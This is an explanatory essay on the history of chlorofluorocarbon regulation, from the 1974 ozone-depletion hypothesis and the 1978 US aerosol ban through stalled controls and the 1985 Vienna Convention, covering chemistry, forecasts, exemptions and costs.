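# Chlorofluorocarbon regulation: early precaution, later tightening, and whether the sequence suits AI

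## What are CFCs, and why did scientists suspect them of destroying ozone?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers first used them in refrigerators and later in spray cans, air conditioners, foams and cleaning solvents. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, break apart there and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. A few governments banned most CFC spray cans later that decade, before anyone had measured any ozone loss. An international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, followed in 1987, and its parties have since tightened it into a near-total ban on making CFCs.

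### The ozone layer

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule (O₃) instead of the usual two (O₂). On average, only about three in every ten million molecules of air are ozone. Roughly 90% of it lies between 10 and 50 km up, mostly in the stratosphere. *Stratospheric ozone depletion* (Rowland, 2006) explains that ozone and ordinary oxygen together block all solar ultraviolet radiation with wavelengths below about 290 nanometres. Ozone also weakens UV-B, the band of slightly longer wavelengths that causes sunburn and skin cancer. It turns the absorbed energy into heat, so the stratosphere grows warmer with height. This keeps its layers from mixing, and its air takes several years to turn over.

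Scientists measure the ozone above a point on the ground in Dobson units, named after G. M. B. Dobson, who began regular measurements near Oxford in the 1920s. About 300 units is typical.

Ozone forms when ultraviolet light splits an O₂ molecule into two oxygen atoms, and each atom joins another O₂ to make O₃. Light can also split ozone, but the freed atom usually joins another O₂, so the total amount of ozone stays the same. Ozone is permanently lost when it reacts with a free oxygen atom to form ordinary oxygen (O₃ + O → 2 O₂). Sydney Chapman added this reaction to his scheme in 1930, and for about thirty years the scheme seemed to explain how much ozone the air held. Better measurements then suggested that the air held perhaps half the ozone the scheme implied, so some other process had to be removing it.

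Chemists found that the missing process was catalysis, in which a substance speeds up a reaction without being used up. Fragments of water vapour explained part of the gap, and nitrogen oxides explained more. In 1970 Paul Crutzen recognised that most of the stratosphere's nitrogen oxides come from nitrous oxide, which microbes release from soil and sea. This meant that a gas making up only about 0.3 parts per million of the air could help to determine how much ozone the stratosphere holds.

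### The supersonic transport dispute

Ozone loss became a public question because of aeroplanes. Boeing was planning a supersonic passenger jet and Britain and France were developing Concorde, with a possible market of up to 500 aircraft for each. These jets would cruise at 17 to 20 km, far above ordinary airliners. Their engines would heat the air enough to make nitrogen and oxygen combine into nitric oxide (NO), and would release it directly into the stratosphere, where it attacks ozone in a repeating pair of reactions:

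NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂
NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

Crutzen and the chemist Harold Johnston both published warnings in 1971. Opponents of the aircraft went further that year and asserted that the exhaust could severely disturb the world's weather (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988, *Averting Catastrophe*). People objected to the prospect of sonic booms as well as the possible harm to ozone. Congress stopped supporting the Boeing project that year and ordered a large research programme on the stratosphere, the Climatic Impact Assessment Program, which ran until 1974.

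The atmospheric scientist Gérard Mégie wrote in *From Stratospheric Ozone to Climate Change* (2006) that the threat from the aircraft's nitrogen oxides turned out, several years later, to be scientifically unfounded. He can only have meant what the aircraft would have added, because the nitrogen reactions are real and Rowland counts them among the three most important catalytic chains in the stratosphere. The dispute also led to much better knowledge of the chemistry. By 1977, different laboratories agreed on many of the nitrogen reaction rates to within 25 to 40%. *Chlorofluoromethanes and the Stratosphere* (Hudson, 1977), the report of a NASA workshop, put this near the limit of what anyone could then measure.

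Scientists had hardly discussed chlorine's effect on ozone. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone catalytically, but they were considering volcanoes and the exhaust from the planned Space Shuttle's boosters as its sources.

### Uses of CFCs

Chemists first made CFCs in 1928, as coolants for refrigerators. They are inert at room temperature, so they neither burn nor corrode the equipment that holds them. They turn liquid at pressures not far from that of ordinary air, which suits both cooling circuits and spray cans, and they dissolve many kinds of dirt. Manufacturers later used them as spray propellants, as coolants in car air conditioners, as cleaning fluids for microelectronics and to puff up plastic foam. Demand grew by about 10% a year from 1950 to 1975. By 1978, on Mégie's figures, the world was making about 800,000 tonnes of CFCs and related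 compounds a year, and almost half of American production went into spray cans.

The two main CFC products were CFC-11 (CCl₃F) and CFC-12 (CCl₂F₂). They react with almost nothing, so they seemed unlikely to do harm, and nobody had much reason to ask where they went after use.

### The 1974 hypothesis

James Lovelock, a British scientist, had built a detector sensitive enough to find CFC-11 in ordinary air. On a voyage from England to Antarctica in 1971, he found it in every sample, at 40 to 70 parts per trillion. At those concentrations, the atmosphere held roughly as much CFC-11 as industry had ever made, so most of the gas had escaped and little had broken down. Rowland heard of the result in 1972 and decided to predict what would happen to the gas. Molina joined his group the next year and chose the problem from several Rowland offered him. Rowland said that neither of them had significant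 experience in atmospheric chemistry.

Three processes remove most pollutants from the lower atmosphere. Visible sunlight breaks up coloured gases such as chlorine within about an hour. Rain washes out soluble gases such as hydrogen chloride, typically within a few months. Hydroxyl, a reactive fragment made of one oxygen and one hydrogen atom, reacts with almost anything that has a carbon-hydrogen bond. CFCs were useful because they are stable, but that stability also keeps them in the air. They are transparent to visible sunlight, barely dissolve in water and contain no hydrogen, so none of these processes removes them.

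The molecules therefore wander, usually for decades, until some reach an altitude of around 30 km. More than 98% of the atmosphere lies below that height, including most of the ozone that would otherwise shield them. CFC-11 absorbs ultraviolet light at wavelengths shorter than about 230 nanometres, and at 30 km there is enough of it to knock a chlorine atom loose:

CCl₃F + ultraviolet light → Cl + CCl₂F

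The free chlorine atom almost always hits ozone first and takes one of its oxygen atoms. The product, chlorine monoxide (ClO), then meets a loose oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The two reactions add up to O₃ + O → 2 O₂, the same permanent loss of ozone that Chapman had described. The second reaction releases the chlorine atom that entered the first, so the atom can react with another ozone molecule.

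Other reactions interrupt the cycle. About once in a thousand encounters, the chlorine atom reacts with methane instead of ozone and becomes hydrogen chloride (HCl). If it stayed in that form, each atom would destroy about a thousand ozone molecules. But hydroxyl breaks up hydrogen chloride and frees the chlorine to react with ozone again, so the total can reach many thousands. Chlorine monoxide can also combine with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate, which sunlight later breaks apart. Chemists call such compounds reservoirs because they store chlorine without removing it. An atom permanently stops destroying ozone only when slow air movements carry it down to the lower atmosphere and rain washes it out.

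Molina and Rowland then calculated how much ozone would be lost if emissions stayed at the 1972 level far into the twenty-first century. By then, CFCs in the air would reach several parts per billion. At 35 to 40 km, chlorine would destroy at least as much ozone as the natural hydrogen and nitrogen chains did, and total ozone would settle 10% or more below its starting level. If emissions kept growing, the losses would be larger. The two chemists called for a worldwide ban on production. Their calculation covered only reactions between gases, since almost nothing was known about chlorine reacting on the surfaces of particles. Those surface reactions later proved very important over Antarctica.

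### Lifetimes and delayed harm

The atmospheric lifetime of a gas is the time it takes for its amount to fall to about 37% of the starting value once emissions stop. If the lifetime is τ years, the share left after t years is e^(−t/τ). Molina and Rowland estimated lifetimes of 40 to 60 years for CFC-11 and 75 to 150 years for CFC-12. The World Meteorological Organization's 2003 assessment, which Rowland cites, gave 45 and 100 years. With the 2003 figures, about a third of the CFC-11 and three fifths of the CFC-12 would remain in the air 50 years after emissions stopped.

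Long lifetimes also mean that concentrations keep rising long after emissions level off. They stop rising only when yearly losses match yearly releases, which happens when the air holds τ years' worth of emissions, where τ is the gas's average lifetime in years. In the early 1970s the air held about five years' worth. Even with no further growth in production, CFC-11 was on course to reach roughly nine times its level at the time, and CFC-12 roughly twenty times.

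CFCs also take years to reach the stratosphere after they are made. A spray can releases them at once, a refrigerator after several years, and rigid foam perhaps decades after manufacture. The gas then takes another three to five years to rise to the stratosphere. Mégie put the average gap between production and damage at ten years, and noted that chlorine in the stratosphere peaked only around 2000, several years after CFC production had virtually stopped. The ozone loss measured at any given moment is therefore smaller than the loss that past production will eventually cause.

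How long a chemical lasts in the atmosphere also helps determine how harmful it is compared with others. Regulators compare chemicals by ozone depletion potential, the ozone loss a chemical causes relative to the same mass of CFC-11, which scores 1. A compound that contains hydrogen scores much lower, because hydroxyl destroys most of it before it can reach the stratosphere. Chemists later used this property to design the CFC substitutes known as HCFCs. Halons, fire-extinguishing chemicals related to CFCs, score high because they contain bromine, and a bromine atom destroys roughly fifty times as much ozone as a chlorine atom.

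### The evidence by 1976

Sceptics wanted measurements from the real atmosphere. They objected, among other things, that a CFC-11 molecule weighs 4.7 times as much as the average molecule of air and might never reach the stratosphere. In 1975 two research groups sent up balloons carrying empty metal spheres, with valves that opened at set pressures to take in air at known heights. The samples showed that CFC-11 does reach the stratosphere. Its concentration fell with altitude as Molina and Rowland had calculated the year before, which showed that something destroys the gas at the predicted height.

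Laboratory work supported the proposed cause by showing that CFCs release chlorine when they absorb the short ultraviolet wavelengths found at that height. The later steps were less certain, and in 1977 Hudson still listed the fate of the remaining fragments as poorly understood.

Scientists could test the next step in the argument by measuring hydrogen chloride. If chlorine breaks free at high altitude, this reservoir gas should become more abundant with height. Measurements published in 1975 and 1976, some made with infrared instruments and others with chemically treated filters, found almost none at the bottom of the stratosphere and 1.0 to 1.5 parts per billion at 28 to 30 km. However, the error was about half a part per billion, and one set of filter samples showed an unexplained dip above 25 km. The results fitted the hypothesis, but they could not identify where the chlorine came from,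 so they did not show that CFCs were the main source. Methyl chloride, a largely natural gas, supplies the stratosphere with about 0.6 parts per billion of chlorine, which is close to the lowest level of hydrogen chloride consistent with the measurements.

The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the case in two reports released on 13 September 1976. One dealt mainly with the chemistry and movement of the gases and the other with the environmental effects of releasing them, according to *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences* (1977). The academy concluded that emissions at the 1973 rate would eventually remove about 7% of stratospheric ozone, with a possible range of 2 to 20%. It expected the loss to begin at around 0.1% a year and reach 3.5% after fifty years, according to *Aerosol sprays: timing the phaseout* in *Resources*.

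Scientists could not have detected a decline that slow in the records of the time. Ozone varies with the seasons, the weather and a roughly two-year cycle, and it drifts over longer periods for reasons scientists did not understand. Ozone over the northern temperate zone had increased by about 5% between 1963 and 1970, while CFC production was growing fast. Most stations had less than twenty years of data, and the main network had only three working stations in the tropics. One statistical study that Hudson discusses estimated that a steady trend would have to reach 0.26% a year to be detectable after six years of observation. The academy forecast less than half that rate for the early years.

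Ozone loss seemed easier to detect at 35 to 45 km, where models predicted the heaviest loss, around 60%. But the ground-based method with the longest record at those heights had already proved unreliable. After Mount Agung erupted in Indonesia in 1963, Australian stations recorded a large drop in ozone above 40 km, most or all of which was probably a measurement error caused by volcanic dust lower down. The NASA workshop expected better satellites and rockets to give a conclusive answer by 1980.

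One way to regulate under such conditions is to take partial action early and tighten it later. A government imposes a limited, affordable restriction before anyone has proved the harm, then makes it stricter or wider as evidence and substitutes arrive. The spray-can bans of the late 1970s are the usual example of the first step. Morone and Woodhouse, whose "intelligent trial and error" is a fuller version of the idea, point out that ordinary trial and error works badly where mistakes affect the whole globe, take decades to show and cannot easily be undone. A partial restriction can slow such a danger but not remove it. Mégie calculated that if the world had halved CFC production in 1978, chlorine in the stratosphere would still have kept rising, but it would have reached the level associated with the ozone hole in about 1988 instead of 1980, leaving eight more years to decide on a second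 cut.

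## Why were CFC aerosols banned before any ozone loss had been measured?

The US government banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 because officials judged that waiting for a measured loss would be riskier than giving up a product people could easily replace. Ozone levels vary so much naturally that, according to Morone and Woodhouse, most scientists doubted that direct measurements could confirm that CFCs were depleting ozone until about 5% of the ozone was gone. By then, the CFCs already in the air would keep destroying ozone for decades. Spray cans were also the largest source of American CFC emissions, and at least half of the cans on sale already used other propellants.

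### From the first hearing to the academy's advice

Major American newspapers reported the Molina-Rowland hypothesis in autumn 1974, and Congress held a hearing on it that December. That month Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFCs as propellants in products such as hairspray and deodorant, according to Morris's *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*. Committees of both houses held more hearings in 1975.

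A federal task force that year called CFCs "a legitimate cause for concern" and took for granted that the government should ban them in sprays. Morone and Woodhouse recount that it also concluded the government should ban them in new refrigerators and air conditioners, unless new evidence contradicted what scientists then knew. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then studied what such restrictions would cost.

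The National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, then reviewed the science again. Its reports of September 1976 confirmed the danger, with an eventual ozone loss of about 7%, but its committee recommended a "strictly limited delay" of up to two years before any government regulation, so that new measurements in the stratosphere could narrow the uncertainty. The committee thought a short wait would do little harm. The academy forecast an ozone loss of about 0.1% a year at first, which would be roughly 0.2% over two years.

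Officials accepted the science but started work on a ban immediately. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversaw most of the products concerned, announced in November 1976 that it intended to phase out non-essential CFC sprays. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission, or CPSC, for a ban on sprays such as household cleaners, and the commission told its staff to draft one. In May 1977 the FDA, the EPA and the commission proposed a joint timetable:

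- From 15 October 1978, chemical companies could no longer make CFCs for use in most sprays.
- From 15 December 1978, companies could no longer fill cans with them.
- From 15 April 1979, companies could no longer ship such cans across state lines.

The agencies issued the final rules on 17 March 1978 (Federal Register, 1993) and kept these dates. Shops could sell cans already in distribution until stocks ran out (EPA, *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15*, 1978).

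In its final rule, held in the Reagan Library folder *Stratospheric Ozone I (4 of 8)* (2024), the FDA emphasized that the first deadline came 25 months after the academy's reports. Researchers would have the full two years the academy wanted, and manufacturers would spend part of that time preparing to comply. The FDA also promised to postpone or withdraw the ban if new research cleared CFCs. This made the decision easier to defend, because the government could reverse a mistaken aerosol ban within months, but nobody could remove CFCs from the stratosphere.

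### The fall in sales before the ban

American sales of CFCs for spray cans fell by about 40% in the two or three years before the FDA issued its rule. Morris attributes the drop to a consumer boycott that began in 1975 and pushed companies to bring substitutes to market quickly. Some companies and states also acted before the federal government did. In 1975, S. C. Johnson, a maker of household waxes and polishes, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its American sprays, and Oregon passed the first state ban.

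The FDA credited most of the fall to publicity about the ozone layer and industry advertising, and acknowledged that companies had switched voluntarily. Makers of deodorants and hair products were heavily advertising pumps and sprays with other propellants. Federal warning labels can explain little of the fall, because the FDA required them only from 31 October 1977. The agency had ordered them to encourage people to buy fewer CFC sprays while the ban was pending.

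Manufacturers argued that because sales of CFC sprays were already falling, regulators could delay a ban by 12 to 18 months without more gas entering the air than the original risk estimates had assumed. The FDA replied that world production had not fallen markedly despite the American decline, and that new research had meanwhile roughly doubled the predicted ozone loss. The agency took the fall in sales as a sign that the public supported a ban.

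### The legal test and the burden of proof

In August 1977, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to give the EPA until late 1978 to restrict CFC sprays if the agency concluded that they could "reasonably be anticipated to cause or contribute to" a danger to people's health or welfare. The EPA needed good grounds to expect danger, but it did not need a measured ozone loss or a cancer case traced to CFCs. The words "or contribute to" also meant that it did not have to prove CFCs were the only threat to ozone. It could act before the deadline if it found a "significant risk".

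The 1978 ban rested on laws other than the amendments, although Morone and Woodhouse present it as following from this provision. The three agencies had proposed the ban in May 1977, three months before Congress passed the amendments. The FDA relied mainly on the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, under which it declared most CFC-propelled products "adulterated and/or misbranded". It also cited the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. The EPA used the newly passed Toxic Substances Control Act, which gave it such broad power over sprays that the CPSC left household products to it. The FDA regulated about 85% of CFC-propelled products, so most of the ban rested on a law about unsafe food and medicines.

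The agencies could act without proof of harm under these laws too. The FDA wrote that it "need not wait for actual injury to occur before acting to protect the public". The Clean Air Act amendments were still important because they showed that Congress accepted the lower standard. They also required regular updates on the science and authorised the EPA to restrict CFCs in other uses.

Russell Peterson, who chaired the White House's Council on Environmental Quality and had worked at the CFC maker DuPont for 26 years, said that "chemicals are not innocent until proven guilty". Read literally, this would require a manufacturer to prove a chemical safe before selling it. The government did not go that far and still had to build a case against CFCs, but it could base that case on laboratory chemistry, air samples and a model of the expected ozone loss.

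### The argument over waiting for proof

Companies were selling $400 million to $450 million of CFCs and similar products a year in the United States. Their representatives accepted the first steps of the hypothesis within about a year, after balloon samples and laboratory tests had confirmed them, but said the size of the effect was still unknown. One spokesperson, quoted by Morone and Woodhouse, wanted "a better test in nature before demolishing a major industry". The American Chemical Society warned that the government was setting a dangerous precedent by basing a regulation on an unverified scientific prediction for the first time. It supported the aim of protecting the public, but wanted more measurements first and a formal review built into the rule.

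Other companies and groups asked the FDA for delays of up to three years. One major manufacturer asked the agency to delay the final rule until June 1978 so that the academy could review new data, but accepted the existing deadlines. Several pointed to differences between the models and the real atmosphere. For example, one satellite had recorded four times as much ozone at 50 km as the models predicted. The FDA answered that so little ozone lies that high that even a large error there would barely change the predicted total loss.

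Another objection was that the ozone layer would repair itself. If chlorine destroyed ozone high in the stratosphere, more ultraviolet light would pass through and make new ozone lower down. The FDA agreed that this happens, but the models already included it and still predicted a large net loss. Even a complete repair would move ozone to a lower altitude, which might affect the climate.

In the rule held by the Reagan Library, the FDA argued more broadly that nobody could say when the uncertainty would end. Further research might settle one question and open another, and the public would be at risk in the meantime. The agency was most concerned about skin cancers other than melanoma. These cancers are more common nearer the equator, on sun-exposed parts of the body and among people who work outdoors, which suggests that sunlight is a cause. Molina and Rowland had estimated that each 1% loss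 of ozone would raise skin cancer by 2%. The FDA argued that a forecast of cancer cases could be wrong by a factor of two to four and still show whether the harm would be trivial or serious.

The forecast of ozone loss had risen since 1976, although industry had hoped that waiting would lower it. Chemists had remeasured the reaction between nitric oxide and a fragment of water vapour and found it much faster than previously thought. In the models, the faster reaction meant that chlorine destroyed more ozone and nitrogen oxides destroyed less. A NASA assessment now predicted that emissions at the 1975 rate would eventually destroy 10.8 to 16.5% of the ozone, compared with the academy's 7%. The FDA used this as a reason not to delay. But a forecast that could double because of one laboratory result could also fall again, as it did after 1979. In a December 1977 update, the academy thought further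 changes this large were becoming less likely but could not rule them out.

The argument from delayed harm was stronger because it did not depend on any particular forecast. A regulator who waited until ozone loss could be measured would have to accept that loss, plus the further loss from CFCs already released. The academy could reasonably recommend delaying regulation by two years, since two more years of emissions would add little harm, but during an open-ended wait for proof the harm would keep building up.

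### Substitutes, exemptions and cost

CFC sprays were unusually easy to replace. Americans bought about 2.4 billion spray cans a year, and the CPSC estimated that the ban would affect between a third and a half of them. The rest already used other propellants. Companies could switch to hydrocarbon gases, which were cheaper but flammable, or to compressed gases, which gave a poorer spray. They could also sell the same product in a pump bottle or as a stick or cream.

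Each alternative had drawbacks. Pump makers could produce only about 300 million units a year, so the FDA expected shortages at first, although the makers might double their output annually. Some companies mixed methylene chloride into hydrocarbon propellants to make them less flammable, but that chemical had caused mutations in bacteria, and researchers were testing whether it caused cancer. Two early HCFCs seemed technically the best replacements, but they also caused mutations in bacteria, and DuPont and Allied Chemical advised against using them in consumer sprays until further tests showed they were safe. Manufacturers asked for more time to complete those tests. The FDA refused because pumps and creams were available and it saw no reason to keep releasing CFCs while companies looked for a better propellant.

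For exemptions, the FDA put the burden of proof on the applicant. Anyone who wanted to keep using a CFC propellant had to show that no technically feasible alternative existed and that the product gave a substantial public benefit people could not get otherwise. The applicant also had to show that the product would release little CFC, or that the benefit justified the release. Under the rule in the Reagan Library folder, five groups of products qualified:

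- steroid sprays that patients inhale through the nose
- steroid sprays that patients inhale through the mouth
- inhalers that open the airways
- contraceptive foams
- an inhaled migraine drug, ergotamine tartrate

The migraine drug was exempted after its maker submitted data during the public comment period showing that the spray worked as fast as an injection, and pointed out that patients with nausea often could not keep a tablet down. The FDA refused to exempt a dry shampoo for hospital patients because a pump could deliver it, and a protective hand lotion for dentists because similar creams existed. It also withdrew a planned exemption for a spray that preserves cell samples for cancer tests, after finding that a pump or dropper worked as well. The EPA separately exempted certain insecticides, aircraft maintenance products and electrical cleaning sprays.

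The expected costs were modest. The EPA estimated that the aerosol industry would lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years. Consumers might save $58 million to $240 million a year, because products without CFCs typically cost 8 to 19 cents less. Those savings exclude the loss to people who preferred CFC sprays, which the FDA very roughly estimated at $228 million. The FDA also expected about 1,700 job losses over an 18-month phase-out, mainly at companies that filled cans or made cans and valves. Firms making pumps and other substitutes would create some new jobs, but small fillers that could not afford new equipment might close.

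Critics also said a ban would take away consumers' freedom to choose, and one commenter suggested a tax instead. The FDA doubted that a tax would cut sales enough and noted that Congress would have to pass it. It also objected that people willing to pay more for a spray should not decide how much risk everyone else bore. Some commenters compared the danger from CFCs with the greater danger from alcohol and tobacco, but drinkers and smokers bear much of that risk themselves. Alexander Schmidt, who headed the FDA in 1976, called the spray-can decision "a simple case of negligible benefit measured against possible catastrophic risk".

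### Other countries

By 1980, only Sweden and Canada had joined the United States in banning CFC sprays, according to Morone and Woodhouse. Norway and Denmark soon followed. The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, took weaker measures, reducing its use of CFCs in sprays somewhat and stopping construction of new CFC factories. But its existing factories had so much spare capacity that forecasters did not expect them to reach full output until about 2000, so Morone and Woodhouse judged that the halt in construction had no real effect on emissions.

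The Europeans had access to much the same science. In March 1977 experts at a United Nations meeting agreed that CFC emissions were a matter of concern. A month later, officials from 13 of the leading countries that made or used CFCs agreed that ozone depletion needed close attention, but they disagreed on how urgent it was and whether to act early. The cost of replacing spray cans can't fully explain the difference either, since the substitutes American companies adopted were not secret or unusually expensive.

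Morone and Woodhouse explain the general reluctance to restrict CFCs as a common-resource problem. A country that restricts them bears the cost alone, but every country shares the benefit, and others can keep emitting. Some American commenters argued for delay on this basis. The United States was in a better position than most to act alone, because its spray cans accounted for a large part of world CFC production. A smaller country could ban all CFC sprays and barely change the global total. Sweden, Norway and Denmark banned them anyway, which helped show that people could manage without them.

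American rules also applied only within the United States. One commenter asked the FDA to stop the foreign subsidiaries of American companies from making or selling CFCs for sprays. The agency replied that it had no legal power to do so.

### How precautionary the ban was

Regulators acted before anyone had measured ozone loss, but the ban they imposed was narrow. Morris counts it as an early step in the precautionary approach that the Montreal Protocol later applied worldwide, though he dates it to 1976, when the agencies had only announced their plans. Morone and Woodhouse call the ban expedient. They argue that banning every chemical that destroys ozone would have been safest, but extremely costly and perhaps impossible. The EPA instead removed a use that people could do without and gained time for more research.

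How much the ban cut emissions depends on the starting point. The CPSC estimated that propellants produced about 60% of American CFC emissions. They made up a smaller share of production, nearly half, but spray cans release their gas at once. Sales had fallen by 40% before the rules took effect. If the 60% figure describes emissions before that fall, consumers and companies had already cut the American total by about a quarter, and the ban removed most of the remaining propellant emissions, which equaled 36% of the original total. The ban also made the change harder to reverse, since companies that had switched to other propellants no longer had to compete with companies still using CFCs.

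Even in spray cans, the agencies prohibited CFCs only as propellants, so companies could still use them as solvents or active ingredients, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). For example, a spray made entirely of CFCs that numbed sore muscles by chilling the skin remained legal because the CFCs were the active ingredient.

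The ban's larger omission was CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and cleaning solvents, which produced the other 40% or so of American emissions. The 1975 task force had wanted to include new refrigerators and air conditioners, whose manufacturers said they had no affordable substitute for CFCs. Foam was harder to defend, since, as Morone and Woodhouse remark, moulded seat cushions are hardly as essential as refrigeration. The agencies held public meetings on these uses in October 1977 and February 1978, and the EPA expected to decide in 1979 whether to control CFCs in cooling equipment.

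## Why did controls stall between 1978 and 1985?

After the aerosol ban, the EPA tried to limit all remaining uses of CFCs and failed. Industry organised against the agency's 1980 proposal when forecasts of ozone loss were at their highest. The forecasts then fell for several years, which weakened the case for further controls. When CFC use began to rise again in 1983, neither the United States nor the European Community had a limit that would restrain it.

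### The 1980 production cap

Morone and Woodhouse write that the EPA gave up the idea of banning CFCs as refrigerants, partly because manufacturers said they had no affordable substitute. In 1980 the agency instead proposed a ceiling on total American production of CFCs for all uses.

Few regulations set this kind of overall ceiling. Car emission standards, for example, limit what each car may emit but not the number of cars, so total pollution can grow even if every car complies. The EPA took the idea of a ceiling from the European Community, but the American ceiling would have applied to production itself, whereas the European halt on new factories left existing ones free to produce more.

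The EPA planned to auction the right to produce CFCs. Manufacturers would bid for permits, each covering a fixed quantity, and raise their prices to recover the cost. Customers with cheap alternatives would switch first, and those without would pay more. The FDA had judged exemptions for sprays product by product, but the EPA would not have to choose between uses such as foam cushions and refrigerators. The lack of a substitute in one industry would no longer be a reason to leave all industries unregulated.

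The proposal drew about 2,000 formal complaints. Much of the opposition came from the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 corporations. The aerosol ban had mainly affected companies that could change propellants, but a general cap threatened to raise costs for every business that bought CFCs, including those that had no substitute. In March 1982 the EPA announced that it would soon propose holding production at the 1981 level, but it never made the proposal.

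Chemical companies had little reason to develop replacements that would cost more than CFCs unless they expected new controls. When new controls began to look less likely in the early 1980s, DuPont and other manufacturers suspended most of their research on substitutes. The lack of substitutes was in turn one of the main arguments against regulation.

### The rise and fall of the forecasts

The National Research Council published four main forecasts of ozone loss between 1976 and 1984. Their headline figures are for the eventual loss, after emissions have continued long enough for ozone to settle at a new level.

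| Report | Projected ozone loss | Emissions assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% | Constant at the 1973 rate |
| 1979 | 16.5% | Constant at the rate of the time |
| 1979, growth case | At least 30% | Growing 7% a year until 2000 |
| 1982 | 5–9% | Constant; an appendix used the 1975 rate |
| 1984 | 2–4% | No rate given by Morone and Woodhouse |
| 1984, high case | Perhaps 10% by 2040 | "Certain circumstances" |

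Accounts differ on some of these numbers. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) puts the 1976 figure at 7.5%. For 1982, Morone and Woodhouse give a range of 6 to 12%, while the atmospheric chemist Ralph Cicerone put the loss at perhaps 6% in an appendix to the report. These differences are small compared with the swing from 7% to 16.5% and back.

The 1979 figure came from the National Research Council's *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Halocarbons* (1979), written by a panel under Harold Schiff of York University in Toronto. The report had a separate appendix on the uncertainty in the eventual ozone loss. According to Jacobs, the panel expected half of the loss within 30 years, while a British government report doubted whether such estimates meant much. Governments that did not want to act could therefore cite official scientific advice.

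Most of the later fall in predicted ozone loss came from laboratory work. In *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, Cicerone listed five main changes to the chemical data since 1979. Four were faster rates for reactions that use up hydroxyl, the radical that frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride. The fifth was that sunlight breaks up peroxynitric acid, which reacts with hydroxyl, more slowly than chemists had thought. These changes reduced hydroxyl in the models below 30 km, so more chlorine stayed bound in compounds such as hydrogen chloride and predicted ozone loss fell. The changes also brought the models closer to measurements of chlorine monoxide at those heights, which gave scientists some reason to trust the lower forecasts.

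Cicerone nevertheless warned that it "would not be surprising" if the estimates kept oscillating. Nobody had yet detected in the atmosphere several of the compounds on which the result depended, including chlorine nitrate and peroxynitric acid. Most models still treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and reduced the movement of gases to a simple formula. This was a serious weakness because the uncertain chemistry took place in the lower and middle stratosphere, where winds matter as much as reactions. Laboratory corrections could make these models more accurate without adding the processes they left out, and none of the models predicted the ozone hole.

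Scientists were much surer about the upper stratosphere. Cicerone saw no serious doubt that chlorine was strongly attacking ozone at around 40 km. One analysis of satellite data, presented in 1981, found a drop of nearly 9% at that height between 1971 and 1977, although other researchers questioned whether the instrument had stayed stable for so long. The effect on total ozone remained uncertain, because new ozone forming lower down might make up for most of the loss. Cicerone thought researchers had focused too much on the total and too little on shifts of ozone between heights and latitudes.

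Aircraft complicated the measurements further. Ordinary jets release nitrogen oxides at about 10 km, where they help to form ozone rather than destroy it. One research group calculated that growth in air traffic between 1970 and 1980 could have added 1.5% to the total ozone overhead in the northern hemisphere. Instruments that measured only the total could not then have detected an equal loss in the stratosphere.

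### Production guesses inside the numbers

A forecast of ozone loss depends on how much ozone a given amount of CFC destroys and how much CFC people will release. Chemists can improve estimates of the first through measurement, but future emissions depend on prices, incomes and politics. Morone and Woodhouse point out that atmospheric scientists have no special expertise in these. The reports combined both quantities in one percentage, so readers could easily mistake the whole forecast for a scientific finding.

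The 1979 report shows how much the forecast depended on future emissions. The panel expected ozone to fall by 16.5% if emissions stayed constant, and by at least 30% with 7% annual growth until 2000. Growth at that rate would roughly quadruple production. Changing the growth assumption therefore added more to the forecast than three years of revisions to the chemistry had.

Cicerone assumed constant emissions when he plotted the history of the estimates, so the ups and downs in his graph reflect only changes in the science. That assumption is sensible for comparing one year's understanding of the chemistry with another's, but it is a poor forecast of what an unregulated industry will emit. The 1984 report acknowledged that ozone could fall by perhaps 10% by 2040, but it emphasised the 2 to 4% figure, and so did the press. It even said total ozone might increase by 1%.

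Morone and Woodhouse criticize the committees for not setting out separate forecasts for low, medium and high growth, though not for hiding their assumptions. The criticism is a little unfair to the 1979 panel, which did publish a growth case. A full set of forecasts would have let officials decide how much growth they were willing to risk and then check each year whether sales stayed within it. It would also have made clear that the government had to decide whether to let CFC use grow, a question that laboratory research could not settle.

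### Rising use and the Vienna Convention

CFC use began to increase sharply in 1983, after nearly a decade of reduced sales. Much of the earlier decline had come from spray cans, but once American companies had switched propellants, spray cans offered few further reductions. Growth in other uses could then push the total back up, and makers of plastic foam were becoming large customers.

Governments had also left other ozone-depleting substances uncontrolled. Production of methyl chloroform, a degreasing solvent, was doubling every five years. Producers made more than five times as much methyl bromide, a source of bromine, in 1984 as in 1972. Two halons used in fire extinguishers were building up in the air by more than 10% a year. If bromine compounds grew by another 400%, they could destroy 4 to 5% of the world's ozone on top of the loss from chlorine. Morone and Woodhouse observe that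 public concern declined even as scientists identified more threats. They suggest that people may have tired of the subject or found it too complicated.

Forecasts of ozone loss rose again in late 1984 and 1985. Harvard scientists found that above a certain concentration of chlorine in the air, each further increase might destroy more ozone than the last. If CFC use kept growing at its recent pace, the atmosphere could reach that point within two generations, and the eventual ozone loss would be about 15%. Growth therefore looked more dangerous than earlier forecasts had implied, which strengthened the case for the kind of ceiling the EPA had dropped.

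Governments were meanwhile negotiating a treaty. The United States, Canada and a few other countries wanted tougher controls, but most governments did not agree. In March 1985 the negotiators settled for the Vienna Convention, under which countries would cooperate on research and exchange information but which set no limits on CFCs.

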